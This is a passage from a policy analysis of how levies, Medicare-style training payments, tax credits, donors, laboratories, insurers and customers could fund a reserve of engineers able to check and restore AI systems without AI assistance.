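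A levy for an unassisted reserve would need a separate fund and a higher rate than the British one. At the British rate, five laboratories with pay bills of $1 billion each would contribute $25 million a year, about a quarter of the middle case. At 2% they would contribute $100 million. The fund would reimburse a laboratory only for people whom it had trained itself and who had passed an unassisted examination. This would reduce the subsidy for existing courses, and a laboratory that trained more than its share would recover some money from rivals that hired its people away.

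A laboratory that replaced engineers with AI would owe less under a charge on pay, whereas a charge on computing would not fall in this way. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) mentions taxes on AI consumption as a possible way to fund training. It also discusses a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to study taxes on the tokens that AI models generate and, later, on computing hardware. Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserve serious study although they would reduce its own revenue.

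A compulsory levy on laboratories would keep funding the reserve even in years when nothing went wrong, provided the finance ministry couldn't keep the money. It could also fund training for outside checkers without compromising their independence, if an independent board chose the recipients and no laboratory could withdraw its contribution after a critical report.

### Taxpayers, through training posts

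American taxpayers already pay for supervised training in medicine. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the federal government spends about $29 billion a year on residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, provides $21.2 billion of that.

The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of Medicare payment to hospitals that train doctors. Direct payments, about $6.1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, help cover the pay of residents and supervisors. Medicare calculates each hospital's direct payment by multiplying its number of residents by an amount per resident, then by Medicare's share of the hospital's patient days. Indirect payments, about $15.0 billion, compensate hospitals for less efficient care, such as the extra tests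 that residents order while they learn. Together they come to roughly $170,000–180,000 per supported post.

If the government paid laboratories, universities and evaluation bodies in the same way, the direct payment could cover trainees and preceptors, and the indirect payment could cover the slower work of their teams. At $160,000 a place, 360 trainees would cost less than 0.3% of what Medicare spends on residencies.

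Medicare's formula also contains mistakes to avoid. The amount per resident depends mainly on what each hospital spent in the mid-1980s, adjusted for inflation, and ranges from $14,000 to $307,000. The indirect payments may be up to twice what the evidence justifies. Medicare doesn't reduce either payment for the revenue residents bring in. It also pays nothing until training starts, which has discouraged rural hospitals that can't afford to set up a programme. A university without a large training cluster would have the same difficulty.

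In 1997 Congress capped the number of residency posts for which most hospitals could claim Medicare money, based on how many residents they had trained in 1996. Hospitals kept adding residents with other money, mostly in subspecialties that earn more or cost less. This suggests that hospitals would provide some training without a subsidy, but not how many posts would survive if Medicare stopped paying. States have mainly funded primary care and rural training, which hospitals are less likely to fund themselves. In machine learning, a government could similarly leave laboratories to train their own performance engineers and spend public money on independent checkers.

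Medicare has paid for residencies since 1965, although Congress described the arrangement as temporary, until communities found another way to pay. But residents treat patients every day, so hospital staff would notice at once if they disappeared. A reserve that existed only for emergencies would be much easier to cut. Its members could better defend their budget if they also evaluated models for the government and had results to show each year.

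Public money would protect checkers' independence from the laboratories, but not necessarily from the government. An agency that wanted its country to lead in AI might not welcome bad news about a domestic laboratory. Multi-year grants and an appointments board outside the agency would help protect the checkers.

### Tax credits and training grants

Grants to employers are simpler for a government that doesn't want to run training posts. Anthropic's 2025 paper describes a proposal by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, to pay employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position with a structured programme, funded from existing subsidies for higher education. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants companies to be able to deduct the full cost of job-related training immediately, as they already can with AI systems.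 Neither proposal is specific to machine learning, and Anthropic did not necessarily endorse them.

The $10,000 grant is about 2% of the assumed cost of employing a member of the reserve, so it would rarely change a frontier laboratory's decision. Most of the money could also go to juniors whom the laboratory would have hired anyway. If the grant persuaded the laboratory that hires 54 juniors a year to hire 120, the government would pay $1.2 million for 66 more people, or about $18,000 each. If the laboratory hired only 60, the government would pay $600,000 for six more people, or $100,000 each. A government could pay only for juniors above a laboratory's recent average, but this would reward companies that had already cut their hiring.

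By June 2026, Anthropic's policy framework recommended training grants, along with multi-year tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them into substantially different roles as they adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, although shorter programmes tied to particular employers have raised participants' incomes considerably. It also warned that retention credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud.

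The credits might even work against an unassisted reserve, because they reward moving an engineer to a different role when the reserve needs that engineer to keep practising the old one. A government could change the rule so that time in a tested reserve qualified. But the company would still choose whom to train and what to teach, so credits would suit restart teams and reviewers better than outside checkers.

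### Donors and laboratories

A charitable foundation could pay for things that no government or company has yet tried. The proposed trial with 200 doctoral students would cost about $1.7 million plus testing, and its results would be useful to everyone. The foundation would gain knowledge and perhaps some influence over policy. Most foundations, however, prefer to start projects and let others take them over. Funding the middle case permanently would require an endowment of about $2.7 billion, with 4% spent each year. The five restart teams would need less than $300 million, though it would be strange for a charity to pay for something that directly benefits rich companies.

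Private support for medical residencies has traditionally been limited, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some physician specialty groups have supported residencies with money from drug companies and medical device makers, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. A donor whose fortune consists of shares in an AI laboratory would raise the same concern by funding the training of people who check that laboratory's models.

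The laboratories have ample money. In June 2026 Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). That sum would pay for the middle case for nearly two years. But it was for research rather than for training engineers, and a company can end such a voluntary commitment when its priorities change.

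Laboratories would have the most reason to pay for their own restart teams, but Gan and Gan show why they might gradually stop. They simulate an organisation that itself bears all the harm from undetected errors. With a mediocre automated checker, its people keep practising, and they catch 75.0% of errors when the checker fails. With an excellent checker, the organisation sensibly gives up routine practice. It then catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, up from 86.8%, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. After ten periods of rebuilding, the gap between the two cases shrinks to six percentage points.

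These results are from simulations, but they suggest that a laboratory weighing only its own costs and benefits won't reliably maintain a minimum reserve. In the same model, requiring people to always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the excellent checker. Its costs remain well below those of the organisation with the mediocre checker, so it could pay for the requirement from the better checker's savings.

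The incentive is weaker still if other people bear most of the harm. With a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears all the harm keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 23% for one that bears 30% of the harm. A laboratory whose models could damage other companies' systems is in much the same position as the second organisation.

If laboratories paid outside checkers directly, the checkers would have a reason to be lenient. The laboratories could instead pay several years' contributions in advance into a common fund and have no say in who received the money. This would work much like a levy, except that each laboratory could decline to renew.

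### Insurers and large customers

A bank or hospital that depends on a laboratory's models might pay extra for a contract in which the laboratory promised to restore them without AI within a set time. An insurer might charge a laboratory less after watching it pass a drill in restoring its models this way. Both would gain from fewer or shorter failures, so they would have a commercial reason to continue these arrangements.

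Anyone paying for the ability to work without AI first has to know which laboratories have it. Bauer argues that a laboratory could reveal this by promising to compensate customers when its AI fails. The promise costs less for a laboratory with skilled staff, because they can fix more of the failures, so a laboratory without such staff would hesitate to match it.

Contract law limits how far this can go. If *v* is the customer's loss, *G* the agreed payment and *θ* the chance that the customer can prove the company was at fault, the promise protects the customer fully only if:

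*θG* ≥ *v*

A customer who can prove fault half the time therefore needs an agreed payment of twice the loss. Courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce such a payment because they consider it a penalty. Bauer assumes that American business contracts allow only the loss itself, so the expected payment is less than the loss whenever proof is uncertain. American companies would do better to make fault easier to prove, for example by keeping logs and audit trails. A drill that the customer's own expert attends might serve the same purpose.

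Bauer's figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate the effect of any law. He runs a compliance consultancy and has published a practitioners' book based on this research, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His distinction between revealing skill and producing it is still useful, because a laboratory that promises compensation must separately decide to pay for training.

Customers would probably pay only to keep the services they buy running. They would have little reason to pay for training beginners who might work elsewhere, and using a second supplier may protect them more cheaply than funding a restart team at the first. Insurers have a broader interest, because one serious accident could lead many customers to file claims at once. But such accidents are rare, so insurers have few past claims to help them set a discount for keeping a practised team.

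An insurer could also employ some outside checkers. It would be better placed to fund them than the laboratory being checked, because it would want accurate results before selling a policy. However, its findings might stay private, and it would lose the laboratory's business if its checkers were stricter than a competitor's. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring every insurer to use the same drill and report failures.
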